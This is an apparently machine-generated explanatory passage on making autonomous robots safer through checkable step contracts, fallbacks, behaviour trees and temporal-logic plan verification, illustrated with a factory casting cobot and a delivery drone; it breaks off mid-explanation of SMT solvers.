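# Verifiable steps and safe fallbacks for autonomous robots, drones and factory cobots

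## How a robot gets from an instruction to a movement, and where it can go wrong

An autonomous robot is a machine whose software chooses its actions from a goal and from sensor readings. An older industrial robot instead repeats motions that an engineer fixed in advance. Factory arms, wheeled and humanoid robots, and drones can all be autonomous in this sense, and in many of the newest ones a large language model, or another model that learned from data, chooses the actions. This lets one robot do more kinds of jobs, but it also makes the robot's next movement harder to predict, which matters when the movement can burn or crush someone.

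Two invented examples illustrate the problem. The first involves a cobot, the common name for a robot that shares its workspace with people (ISO 10218:2025, the current standard for industrial robots, uses the term "collaborative applications" instead). The robot's arm takes a hot metal casting out of a casting machine and sets it on a cooling tray at one end of a bench. A person works at the other end, trimming castings that have cooled. In the second, a drone carries a parcel to a house, hovers above the back garden and lowers the parcel on a winch line. The garden has no fence around the landing spot, and the drone's only view of it is from a downward camera.

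### The layers of control

Several pieces of software, each doing a different job at a different speed, turn an instruction into a movement. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) sorts them into three roles: interpreting the goal and picking the next step, supplying skills, and controlling the body. The paper includes motion planning in the skills role, but for safety it helps to treat it separately, because a skill and a motion planner miss different things.

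The task planner, which may be a search algorithm or a language model, turns a goal into a sequence of steps. For the cobot, the steps might be to open the machine door, grasp the casting, withdraw, and place the casting on the tray. The planner usually works from a summary of the scene that lists the objects, where a camera last detected them, and the reported result of the previous step. It rarely receives data on forces at the gripper or on anything that has moved since the last picture.

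A skill is a routine that carries out one step, such as grasping or flying to a point. In a conventional factory, an engineer programs each skill. *Planning Method for Skill-Based Control of Robots* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which each skill is a block of code on a programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs a production line. The block contains a small state machine with an expected behaviour for every state, and it sends positions, speeds and tool data to a matching function in the robot's own controller.

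Other skills are learned. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Developers build one by combining what a model has learned from images and text with recordings of robots at work. The VLA outputs a short sequence of movement targets, takes in new images, and then outputs the next sequence. It can do this without outputting a description of each step or a reason for it.

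The motion planner finds a path through space. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) uses the software library MoveIt2 for this. The library calculates which joint angles put the hand at the requested place, then searches for a path that avoids collisions and stays within the joint limits. It checks for collisions only against a geometric model, so its path may run through an obstacle that is missing from the model. Many VLAs skip this layer and send their targets straight to the controller.

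The controller makes the motors follow the path. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give a common form of the calculation for a jointed arm:

u = K(q* − q) + B(v* − v) + f

Here u is the torque to apply at each joint, q* and v* are the desired angle and speed, q and v are the measured ones, K is stiffness, B is damping, and f compensates for gravity, friction or a load. The equation has no term for a casting or a person, so a controller can track a path to within a fraction of a millimetre and still deliver the casting to the wrong place. Gao and colleagues write that controllers correct tracking and contact errors but cannot resolve task-level mistakes.

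The layers differ in speed by a factor of thousands. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives about 50 to 1,000 updates a second for body control and about 5 to 200 for control skills, while a frontier language model may take several seconds to tens of seconds to make one decision. Some designs fall in between, such as Helix, a humanoid system from the company Figure. Its vision-language model runs 7 to 9 times a second and feeds a movement policy that runs 200 times a second, according to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026). Drones have a similar split. Gao and colleagues describe a racing drone, Swift, that uses a camera and inertial sensors to estimate its own motion 100 times a second.

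At the slow end, researchers used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, to generate the reference motions for a humanoid's walk. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator had to pause during every call, which isn't possible in a real garden. In RT-Safe, a simulated city benchmark that keeps running while the model computes its response, models with longer response times had more collisions.

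A controller with a high update rate can still react slowly. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that a controller's nominal frequency does not measure the delay from sensing to response. For example, a skill can issue 200 commands a second that are all based on a single outdated image.

| Layer | Job in the casting cell | Typical time per decision | What it works from | What it misses |
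|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Choose the next step | Seconds to tens of seconds for a frontier language model; about one second for some models trained for the job | Instruction, recent pictures, reports from skills | Forces; changes since the last picture |
| Skill | Grasp or place one casting | 5 to 200 milliseconds | Camera images, joint and gripper readings | Whether this was the right step |
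| Motion planner | Find a path for the arm | On request, once per movement | Geometric model of the arm and its surroundings | Anything absent from the model |
| Controller | Follow the path | 1 to 20 milliseconds | Joint angles and speeds, sometimes forces | Objects, people, the purpose of the motion |
| Safety-rated function | Stop or limit the arm | Acts on its own signal, without waiting for the planner | One or a few dedicated sensors or switches | The task |

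The last row of the table, the safety-rated function, is separate from the chain of command. It is a protective function whose hardware and software meet a stated reliability level under a functional-safety standard. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, trace this tradition to standards such as IEC 61508, under which engineers analyse the hazards and then assign each safety function an integrity level. An emergency stop is one such function, and a light curtain that halts the arm when something breaks its beams is another. These functions deliberately use little information about their surroundings. A light curtain cannot tell a hand from a casting and does not need to, because it halts the arm for either.

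Newer designs add a second kind of monitor. Grid Robotics places an event monitor beside the other layers, where it detects collisions, spoken commands or a person entering the workspace, and can slow or stop the motion without waiting for the planner. The monitor may use a small vision-language model, and can catch events a light curtain would miss. But being independent of the planner does not make it safety-rated, because someone still has to show how reliably its hardware and software work.

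### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery safety, distinguishes several things that everyday speech calls "danger" (ISO, 2010). Harm is "physical injury or damage to health". A hazard is a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

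In the casting cell, the hot metal and the moving arm are hazards from the moment the machine opens. The hazardous situation begins when the worker's hand comes within reach of either, and the harm is the burn. With the drone, the hazard is the hanging parcel, and the hazardous situation begins when someone walks beneath it.

The distinction matters because a robot's errors and hazards do not always occur together. A drone that fails to release its parcel and flies home has failed without hurting anyone. A cobot that places a casting exactly where planned, but next to a resting hand, has created a hazardous situation without making an error of movement. ISO also tells designers to assume that a hazard will eventually lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures, and warns them not to treat a clean accident record as evidence of low risk.

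ISO 12100 covers only harm to people, so a drone operator needs other rules for a parcel that falls through a greenhouse roof or onto a dog. The standard's wording may change. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026) is a new draft that was open for public comment until 14 September 2026. Its foreword, which the Italian technical site Certifico reproduces, lists modified terms and definitions.

### Three kinds of error

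A plan can be wrong from the start, and executing it perfectly won't fix it. *Guardian* (2025), which trains models to detect robot failures, defines a planning error as an incorrect division of the task into subtasks: the wrong object, the wrong destination, the wrong order, or a missing step. The cobot's planner makes such an error if it sends the hot casting to the worker's end of the bench. The drone's planner makes one if it releases the line after letting out a fixed length, with no step to check that the parcel has reached the ground.

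A skill can fail even when the plan is correct. The cobot's gripper closes on a thin edge of the casting, and the casting slips out halfway to the tray. The drone's hook jams, the release routine reports that it has finished, and the drone climbs away with the parcel still attached. Such false reports are common. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) sorted the failures of robot programs on tasks such as hanging up a tool and inserting a USB-C plug. Misplaced objects made up 49% of all failures, and in 93% of those the program finished without an error, so at least 45% of all failures produced no error message.

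A correct plan can also become wrong if the surroundings change after it is made. The tray was empty in the last picture, but while the arm is moving, the worker puts a pair of gloves on it and leaves a hand there. The garden was clear when the drone arrived, but a child runs out when the parcel is two metres from the grass. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) treats such outside disturbances as largely preventable, for instance by isolating the robot's workspace. That is reasonable for a fenced assembly cell, but a cobot at a shared bench works without a fence, and there is no practical way to keep a family out of its own garden.

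*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) makes a similar division based on three questions: whether the robot understood what the user meant, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality.

Errors are hard to diagnose in practice because different ones can look the same. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable, or the movement late, and the empty gripper alone doesn't show which. An outdated position calls for a fresh look and an unsuitable grasp calls for another grasp, while repeating the same command may fix neither. Learned models make it even harder to tell errors apart. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), experts watched videos of failed household tasks and grouped the causes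 into ten categories. Besides failed grasps and collisions, they found robots mixing up two tasks or doing subtasks in the wrong order. These last two are planning errors, but a VLA may never have written down a plan in which someone could have spotted them.

### Why testing a fixed program is no longer enough

Industrial robot safety developed around programs that stay the same. An engineer writes the program, tests it in the cell and releases it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218-1 and finds the newer one stricter about verification. The manufacturer must verify and validate all design elements and safety functions, and an annex matches individual requirements to methods of checking them. This practice relies on the robot running the same motion in production that passed the test.

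This inference fails for the sequence of steps when a language model plans them. The model writes a new plan for each instruction and scene, so the plan that runs may never have been tested. Good results with a model in one robot also do not guarantee good results in another. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, reported success rates for GPT-6 Astra on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark range from 22% to 85%, depending on the software around the model and the test protocol. In a separate comparison, an interface that offered only ready-made skills raised the success rate of the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 11% to 63% but lowered Astra's from 92% to 61%. Some recent robot agents also revise their own skills and recovery rules from experience, after which the system in use is no longer the one that was tested.

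A VLA can also get the movement itself wrong. No test can cover every camera image it might receive, and its performance can drop when the scene or the wording of the instruction changes. It outputs scaled numbers, which a separate set of metadata converts into physical motion. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) shows that the same numbers produce different movements under different metadata, and concludes that engineers should validate the model and its metadata together. The paper's experiments replayed recorded movements instead of running a live model, which isolates the fault but doesn't show how often it occurs in real installations.

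More testing helps only up to a point. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) surveys mathematical proofs about learned robot behaviour and finds that the most formal methods scale worst. Simulation scales better, but *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) notes that its conclusions depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real operation. Trials on real robots are slow, and *No Free Checker* (2026) adds that a single wrong action can damage the hardware. Standards don't yet fill the gap. *ROBOGATE* (2026) finds limited guidance on learned behaviour in ISO 10218 and its companion ISO/TS 15066, and no established robotic counterpart to the pass-or-fail check that software companies run before a release. That finding favours the paper's own proposal for such a check, which is a reason for some caution, but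 the technical limits above also suggest a gap.

Safety-rated functions run fixed logic, so engineers can still validate them by testing before use. For the learned layers above them, some of the checking has to happen while the robot is working.

### Three design aims

The first aim is to make each step checkable. The designer divides the task into steps and writes a set of conditions for each, called a step contract, that software can compare with sensor readings. For example, the tray must be empty, no hand may be near it, and the gripper must be holding the casting. The second aim is to provide safe fallbacks, which are actions the robot takes when a step cannot safely start or continue. One family of designs, called runtime assurance, switches control from an unverified controller to a simpler, verified one. The third aim is to make failures readable by recording which condition failed,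 at which step and on what evidence, in a form that both the planner and a person can use.

Each aim depends on the other two. A fallback needs a check to trigger it, and the check has to happen while the robot can still act on the result. Detecting that the parcel is still three metres up doesn't help once the drone has released the line. A check also needs a fallback, because without one the drone would detect a child in the garden and keep lowering the parcel.

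The failure record can only be as specific as the checks that feed it. A planner can do little with "placement failed", but from "tray occupied, casting still in gripper" it can work out a next step, and the worker can see the need to keep clear. The record also has to include what the fallback did, because an arm that has backed away with the casting is no longer in the position the old plan was based on. A language-model planner may need tens of seconds to read the record and choose again, so the fallback has to keep the person at the bench safe for at least that long while the gripper holds the hot casting.

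## Dividing a task into steps that can be checked

People who program robots tend to write the movements first and add checks when something goes wrong. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert (2026) logged a session in which building a door-opening routine from an empty file took just under two hours. Only in the last two minutes did the programmer add the condition that stops the robot if the door has not opened. That order is fine in a laboratory with an operator at the screen, but when a robot works next to a worker's hands, it is safer to identify the hazards first, because they determine which conditions need a check.

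*PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a safety system for a mobile robot that carries samples around a chemistry laboratory, follows this order. The team began with what goes wrong in such laboratories, including spills, dropped vials, badly capped samples and contaminated gloves. A laser scanner cannot pick out a vial on the floor, so they added cameras and a gas sensor. While the robot drives, a camera continuously checks the 0.7 metres of floor ahead. Before the arm handles anything, it moves to a fixed inspection pose for a single camera check. If the first check reports a hazard, a slower vision-language model classifies the picture, and the robot either carries on or messages a chemist and waits for permission. The team reports no false alarms or missed detections, but only in hazard scenarios it staged itself. A single check would also not be enough for the casting cell,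 where a hand can reach the tray after the camera has checked it.

The whole procedure has six parts:

1. List the hazards, and for each one the moments when it could reach a person.
2. Cut the task where that exposure changes, where the robot is about to do something it cannot undo, and where a sensor can settle whether the last part worked.
3. Write a contract for each step.
4. Beside every condition, name the sensor that decides it and the reading that counts as a pass.
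5. Mark the irreversible actions, meaning those whose results the robot cannot undo with its own skills.
6. Give every abort condition a fallback that the robot can carry out from any point in the step.

### The four parts of a step contract

A step's preconditions must be true before it may start, its invariants must stay true while it runs, and its effects must be true once it has succeeded. An abort condition is a state that ends the step at once and starts a fallback. Every invariant therefore needs an abort condition for when it breaks, but some abort conditions, such as a time limit, have no corresponding invariant.

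A language from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA comes close to this format. In *A Petri Net Generation Tool for the Verification of Skillset-based Autonomous Systems* (2022), Pelletier, Lesire and colleagues use it to describe the skills of Spot, a four-legged robot. Spot's go-to skill may start only if the motors have power, the robot is in automatic mode and no other skill is controlling it. The robot must also stay in automatic mode while the skill runs (an invariant), so the skill ends immediately if an operator takes manual control. The description lists separate outcomes for success, failure and interruption. According to *Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (2024), code that the software generates from the description monitors the invariants, so engineers don't have to program each check again.

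Whether an action is irreversible often depends on its outcome. After releasing the casting, the arm can pick it up again if it lies flat on the tray, but not if it rolls off onto the floor. The cautious choice is to classify a step by its worst plausible outcome, which makes releasing the casting irreversible. Irreversible steps need stronger confirmation during execution than reversible ones.

### The planning language behind the contracts

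Preconditions and effects come from STRIPS, a planner developed as part of robot research at the Stanford Research Institute (Fikes and Nilsson, *STRIPS*, 1971). It represents each action as a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For example, to push object k from m to n, the robot and the object must both be at m. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n. The planner works largely backwards from the goal. If the goal doesn't follow from the known facts, the planner searches for an action that would help establish it, then tries to achieve that action's precondition.

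In 1998 Drew McDermott released PDDL, the Planning Domain Description Language, which gave planners a common notation for such actions. A PDDL file describes the actions once, and a separate file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal, so the same actions serve many tasks. The early versions treated an action as instantaneous. The extension that Fox and Long (2011) set out in *PDDL2.1*, used in the planning competition of 2002, added duration, with conditions that apply at the start, at the end or over the time between. Placing the casting could look like this:

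```
(:durative-action place-casting
 :parameters (?c - casting ?t - tray)
 :duration (= ?duration 4)
 :condition (and (at start (empty ?t))
                 (at start (holding ?c))
                 (over all (holding ?c))
                 (at start (hands-clear ?t))
                 (over all (hands-clear ?t))
                 (at end   (hands-clear ?t)))
 :effect (and (at end (on ?c ?t))
              (at end (not (holding ?c)))
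              (at end (not (empty ?t)))))
```

The condition about hands appears three times because "over all" in PDDL2.1 covers the interval between the start and end of an action but excludes both end points. That line alone would permit a hand on the tray at the instant the gripper lets go. The two lines about holding the casting are also needed, because the gripper should not let go of hot metal over a bench partway through the action. In Fox and Long's example of a crane loading a truck, the crane has to hold the cargo at the end of the action but may let go of it in between, which leaves the crane free for other work.

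A planner can use this description without any sensor, because `hands-clear` is only a name that is true or false in its model. Fikes and Nilsson warned readers to distinguish the operator, which changes the model during planning, from the routine that moves the robot. *PROSKILL* (2024), which proposes a language for robot skills, makes a similar distinction: the planner needs a description of what an action achieves, while the robot needs a program that also handles interruptions and unexpected events. A step contract connects the two by adding sensors, abort conditions and fallbacks to the planner's description. If a language model does the planning, the contracts should belong to the skills and stay outside the language model's control, so that a new plan cannot loosen them.

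### Behaviour trees

Many robot developers use a behaviour tree, a structure that came from computer games, to run the steps and monitor their conditions. The software sends a signal called a tick from the root of the tree many times a second, and each node that receives a tick returns success, failure or running. The nodes at the tips are actions and conditions. An action may return "running" until it finishes, while a condition checks the state of the world and immediately returns success or failure.

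Other nodes pass the ticks on. A sequence node ticks its children in order, stops at the first one that answers failure or running, and returns that answer. It succeeds only if all its children succeed. A fallback node also goes through its children in order, but it moves on when a child fails and stops at the first that answers success or running. It fails only if every child fails. Here is a small tree for lowering the casting:

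```
Fallback
├─ Sequence
│  ├─ Condition: is the bench zone clear?
│  ├─ Condition: is the casting in the gripper?
│  └─ Action: lower the casting onto the tray
└─ Action: raise the arm and hold still
```

Suppose a tick arrives while the arm is on its way down. The fallback node passes it to the sequence, which ticks the first condition. The scanner beside the bench detects nobody, so the condition returns success. The gripper's jaws are still apart at the width of the casting, so the next condition succeeds too. The lowering action returns running, and the arm keeps moving down. The sequence then returns running, and so does the fallback node, without ticking the second action.

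If the worker reaches for the tray while the arm is lowering, the first condition fails on the next tick. The sequence returns failure without reaching the lowering action, so the tree engine halts that action. The fallback node then moves to its second child, which raises the arm. This works because the nodes start from their leftmost child on every tick. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) specifies that a sequence whose third child is running keeps ticking the first two.

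The name "fallback node" is misleading in a safety context, because the node just tries the next option, whether or not that option is safe. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) gives "selector" as another name for it. In the tree above, the sequence also fails if the casting slips out of the gripper. The node receives the same "failure" result as before, so the arm rises and holds still with an empty gripper while the hot casting lies on the bench. The two failures need different branches, and the designer has to show that each branch leads to a state that is safe for that failure.

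Retrying has a similar limit. In one of Calvert's tests, a person pulled or held a door shut four times while a humanoid tried to open it. The tree sent the hand back to the handle each time, and the person let the door open on the fifth attempt. This was a good test of persistence, but the same branch would run if someone were holding the door shut because a child stood behind it.

Trees can also switch back and forth between actions. If the worker's hand hovers at the edge of the scanned zone, the arm will bob up and down. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a textbook, describes the same problem in a robot that recharges when its battery falls to 20%, charges to just above that level, resumes work and immediately has to recharge. The book solves this by having the robot charge until its battery is full. Similarly, the arm can wait to resume until the zone has been clear for several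 seconds.

### What speaks for trees, state machines and plain lists

A plain list of actions, run one after another, is easy to write and read. The textbook acknowledges that a tree has no advantage over simpler designs where nothing unexpected happens, which can be the case in a fenced cell where people keep the line unchanged. But if someone takes the casting out of the gripper halfway through, the list continues anyway, and after a failure it can only restart from the top.

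A state machine has one active state at a time and explicit transitions to others. Factories have long used state machines, partly because programmable logic controllers directly support a graphical form of them. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) implemented both designs on a mobile robot that fetches and places cubes, using the same underlying skills. The robot behaved the same with both, but the work of building and supervising it differed.

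Their state machine began as a simple chain with 5 nodes and 4 connections. Making it respond to disturbances took 15 changes and left it with 6 nodes and 18 connections, while the tree needed no changes. Most later additions took at least as many edits in the tree as in the state machine. Adding a step that tucks in the arm took 6 edits in the tree and 5 in the state machine, docking at the end took 8 and 5, and recharging whenever the battery runs low took 8 in each. Only an alternative, slower way of driving took fewer edits in the tree, with 2 against 4. For a task of this size, the edit counts alone don't favour trees. The case for trees is that they are easier to extend as the task grows, since an emergency state in their state machine needs a transition from every other state, while in a tree it is one branch near the left.

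State machines are easier for a person to monitor than behavior trees because the current state is explicit and its transitions show what can come next. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) notes that a behavior tree does not represent the current state of execution explicitly, and Iovino and colleagues expect operators to need more training with trees because any action can give way to another at any tick. Some designs combine the two, with a top-level state machine for modes such as "automatic" and "manual" and behavior trees below it to carry out the work. That would suit the casting cell, where the worker has to know which mode the arm is in.

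Software can also generate the tree from the contracts. Starting from the goal, it replaces each unmet condition with an action that achieves it, then does the same for that action's preconditions. Preconditions in the wrong order can trap the robot in an endless loop. If "arm above the tray" comes before "casting in the gripper", the arm moves to the tray empty, leaves to fetch the casting, and turns back as soon as it has left, because the first condition no longer holds. Iovino and colleagues avoid this loop by putting the preconditions in the same order as the plan's actions.

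### The casting task written out

The table applies the procedure to the casting cell. It assumes a weighing sensor under the tray, a force sensor in the wrist, a gripper that measures the distance between its jaws, and a scanner that detects people around the bench and the machine opening. The scanner also triggers the safety-rated stop without going through these contracts. All numbers are illustrative.

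| Step | Preconditions | Invariants | Effects | Abort conditions and fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the machine door | Casting cycle over (machine signal); gripper empty (jaws, wrist force) | Arm outside the machine (joint angles) | Door fully open (door switch) | Door not open after 10 s, or arm position wrong: stop the door and the arm, call the worker |
| 2. Grasp the casting | Door open (switch); casting in place (camera) | Door open (switch); force below limit (wrist force) | Jaws at casting width; weight present after a 1 cm trial lift (wrist force) | Jaws close fully or force too high: open the jaws, back out empty, call the worker. Door moves: stop the door and the arm |
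| 3. Withdraw | Casting held (jaws, wrist force); nobody at the opening (scanner) | The same, and door open (switch) | Arm and casting outside (joint angles, wrist force) | Person approaches or door moves: stop the arm and door, keep the grip. Weight lost: stop, warn of loose hot metal |
| 4. Carry to above the tray | Casting held (jaws, wrist force); tray empty (under 50 g); zone clear (scanner) | Casting held; tray empty; zone clear (same sensors) | Gripper 15 cm above the tray (joint angles) | Person enters or tray fills: stop, keep the grip; resume after 3 s clear. Weight lost: stop, warn of loose hot metal |
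| 5. Lower onto the tray | Tray empty (under 50 g); zone clear (scanner); casting held (jaws, wrist force) | Zone clear (scanner); casting held (jaws); no contact above tray height (wrist force, joint angles) | Tray carries the casting's weight (tray sensor) | Person enters or early contact: raise 10 cm, keep the grip, call the worker. Jaws close: stop, warn of loose hot metal |
| 6. Release and retreat (irreversible) | Full weight on the tray (tray sensor); arm at tray height (joint angles); zone clear (scanner) | Zone clear (scanner); weight stays on the tray (tray sensor) | Gripper empty and clear of the tray (jaws, wrist force, joint angles); weight still on the tray | Person enters before release: keep the grip, wait. Person enters later, or weight shifts: stop the arm, warn the worker |

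The 50-gram limit is there because of work gloves. When the arm moves in, it blocks the view of the camera directly above the tray, but the weighing sensor still registers a pair of gloves or a resting hand.

Steps 4 and 5 need different fallbacks, even though the same person entering the same zone can trigger both. In step 4 the casting is in the air, so stopping the arm keeps it away from the person's hand. In step 5 the casting may already be touching a hand and would keep burning it if the arm stopped, so the arm has to move up instead. It must still be able to do this after the safety-rated stop has acted, which depends on the type of protective stop it uses.

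### How fine the steps should be

If the whole job were one step, "move the casting to the tray", the only check would be for weight on the tray. If no weight appeared, the casting could be in the machine, in the gripper or on the floor, and there would be no record of when it went missing. Coarse steps also lead robots to repeat work unnecessarily. The textbook describes an assembly robot that picks up, assembles and places a part as a single action. If the finished part slips out of the gripper, the robot tries to assemble it again.

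The book's advice is to keep movements together if they always occur together, and to separate those that are useful elsewhere or may need repeating. This isn't quite enough for safety. Lowering and releasing always occur together, so the advice would merge steps 5 and 6. Separating them creates a moment when the tray carries the weight and the gripper is still closed. This is the last moment when the robot can change course.

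Finer steps have a price, mostly in false alarms. If each of n independent checks raises a false alarm in a fraction p of cycles, the share of cycles with at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a cycle, twenty independent checks interrupt about 18% of cycles and sixty interrupt about 45%. Workers who have to restart the robot nearly every other cycle will look for a way to switch the checks off. Requiring several bad readings in a row reduces alarms but adds delay. In half a second, an arm moving at 0.25 metres a second travels another 12.5 centimetres.

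Overly strict limits do the same damage. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), a paper on software agents, observes that weak criteria give little assurance while rigid ones reject valid behaviour. A jaw-width limit that fits only a perfect casting will reject any casting with a rough edge. Large trees become hard to handle. Calvert ran one with 178 nodes and doubts that it could grow much further without optimisation, because loading was delayed and the editor became awkward to use.

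Designers can add checks without adding steps. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), a skill can have intermediate states with their own conditions. For example, a move through an aisle to a loading area remains one skill, but software can check the move in the aisle and end it early if an assumption fails.

### Two common faults

Some contracts contain a condition that cannot be checked with the robot's sensors. An ordinary camera is not enough to check "the casting has cooled", because aluminium at 300 °C looks much like aluminium at room temperature, though a temperature probe in the tray could be used. "The casting lies flat" may also be impossible to check on a particular robot. Calvert, for example, could not yet estimate the orientation of objects reliably, which is why the sorting demonstrations used balls.

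A sensor that usually works can lose its view, but a condition node can return only success or failure, not "unknown" (*Flexible Behavior Trees*, 2022). The result when the sensor can't see therefore depends on how the condition is worded. With the camera blocked, "no hand detected" passes, while "the whole tray is visible and empty" correctly fails.

The other fault is an effect that merely repeats the command. After "open gripper", the contract lists "gripper open", and the software marks it true because it sent the signal. The software copies the STRIPS add list into the robot's memory without checking the gripper, which produces silent failures like those in the tool-hanging and plug-insertion study. Formal notation does not prevent this. In Pelletier and colleagues' description of Spot, the motor power changes to "off" in the model when the power-off skill reports success, but the engineer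 has to supply the code that decides when the skill reports success.

A learned skill can have the same fault. Quartey trains skills to predict their effects as well as their movements, which helps a planner follow progress, but the same model produces both. *Harnessing Agent Skills* recommends a check that is separate from the process that produced the output, and adds that people then have to trust and maintain the checker. In the casting cell, the checker is the weighing sensor under the tray, which detects the casting regardless of what the gripper reports. For the drone, a winch line that stays light as it reels in is evidence that the parcel is still on the grass, while "hook open" only repeats the command.

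## Checking the plan before the robot moves

Once every skill has a contract, software can test a whole plan before the arm moves. This is most useful for plans from a language model, which are often untried. The test catches planning errors, such as a missing step or steps in the wrong order, but it can't detect a casting that slips or a worker who arrives later, because it works only from a description of the bench.

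### Replaying the plan in a model

The checker begins with the initial state, a list of everything that is true at the start. It compares the first action's preconditions with that list. If they hold, it deletes and adds facts according to the action's effects to produce the next state, then tests every invariant in that state. It repeats this for each action in turn. If a condition fails, the checker stops and returns the step and the condition. If nothing fails, it compares the final state with the goal.

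Suppose the machine casts two parts at once, A and B, and someone asks the cobot to put both on the tray. The language model writes the steps for A and repeats them for B.

| Step | Conditions tested | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the door | Gripper empty: true | Door open |
| 2. Grasp A | Door open, A in place: true | Gripper holds A |
| 3. Withdraw | Gripper holds A: true | Arm outside the machine |
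| 4. Carry A to above the tray | Gripper holds A, tray empty: true | Arm above the tray |
| 5. Lower A | Gripper holds A, tray empty: true | Tray no longer empty |
| 6. Release A | Weight on the tray: true | Gripper empty |
| 7. Grasp B | Door open, B in place: true | Gripper holds B |
| 8. Withdraw | Gripper holds B: true | Arm outside the machine |
| 9. Carry B to above the tray | Gripper holds B: true; tray empty: false | None, plan rejected |

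The contracts would also have stopped the arm at step 9 of a real run, but by then it would have been holding hot metal with nowhere to put it.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, a method for training small language models as robot planners, define the precondition test like this:

sᵢ₋₁ ⊨ Pre(aᵢ) for every action aᵢ in the plan

Here sᵢ₋₁ is the state just before action aᵢ, Pre(aᵢ) is the action's preconditions, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The verifier checks, in order, for unreadable output or unknown objects, violated preconditions, broken safety rules, and an unmet goal. The first failure decides the verdict. Even after training against this verifier, the planners succeeded on only 70.5% to 76.0% of the planning tasks, so at least one plan in five still had a fault for the verifier to catch.

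Xu and colleagues also filter out rules that have no effect. They keep a rule in their training data only if it makes the verifier reject a plan that passed before, while some other plan still succeeds. Engineers could test their own rules the same way, since a misspelt rule that never rejects anything looks just like a working rule that no plan has broken.

Plans with branches need a further test because they could get stuck partway with no permitted next step. *Soteria* (2026), a planning system for software agents, also rejects any plan where this could happen. It treats each sub-plan as a single action with its own precondition and effect, which keeps long plans manageable to check. Other systems, such as *SAGE* (2026), run the precondition test again just before sending each action to the robot.

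### Rules about order, distance and time

A precondition applies at one moment, but some rules cover a task from start to finish. One rule in *SLoSa* requires a robot to tighten one nut before another. A plan that reverses this order can still satisfy every precondition and reach the goal of having both nuts tight.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such rules. It adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not": X (in the next state), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). A rule for the casting cell could be:

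¬release U weight_on_tray

In words, the gripper does not release the casting until the tray carries its weight. "Until" also requires the tray to carry the weight eventually, so a plan that never lowers the casting fails too. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that processes the plan one step at a time. This one starts in a waiting state and moves to "satisfied" when the tray carries the weight, or to "violated" if the gripper releases the casting first.

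*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the automaton while the language model is still writing the plan. If the next action would lead to a state from which the plan can no longer satisfy the formula, the software sets that action's probability to zero and the model picks another. To get the formula, SELP has a language model paraphrase the user's command 20 times and write ten formulas for each paraphrase. It then groups logically equivalent formulas and takes one from the largest group. This removes scattered mistakes, but if most of the formulas contain the same misreading of an ambiguous command, SELP will choose one of them.

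*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks the robot's finished plan. A second language model, which never receives the user's text, combines general safety rules with a map of nearby objects and regions to write linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas for that scene. If an automaton rejects the plan, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

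LTL works with facts that are true or false, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts as "near". Signal temporal logic (STL) works with quantities that change over time. For the four seconds in which the arm lowers the casting, a rule could be:

G[0,4] (d(t) ≥ 0.3)

In words, the distance d between the casting and the nearest hand stays at least 0.3 metres from 0 to 4 seconds. STL also has a robustness score, the margin by which a rule holds or fails. For this rule, it is the smallest value of d(t) − 0.3 during the four seconds. If the hand's closest distance is 0.42 metres, the score is +0.12. If it is 0.25 metres, the score is −0.05 and the plan breaks the rule. For an "eventually" rule, the score is the largest value in the interval, because the condition only has to hold at one moment.

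The score is useful when sensors are imprecise. If the distance reading can be off by 5 centimetres, a plan that scores +0.02, a margin of 2 centimetres, may still break the rule. Rules that combine metres with newtons need scaling first, because the calculation takes the smaller number regardless of its unit.

An STL check done before the robot moves has no measured distances to use, so it needs a simulated movement and a guess about where the worker's hand will be. *EvoPlan* (2026) applies its STL rules to measured traces of the robot and its surroundings.

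### Searching all the cases

Replaying one plan from one known starting state takes little computing. It becomes harder when some values are uncertain. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and searches for values that make them all true. To test a safety rule, the engineer asks for values that break it. Suppose the arm stops when a hand comes within 15 centimetres of the casting. The question for the solver is whether the arm can travel further than that before it stands still:

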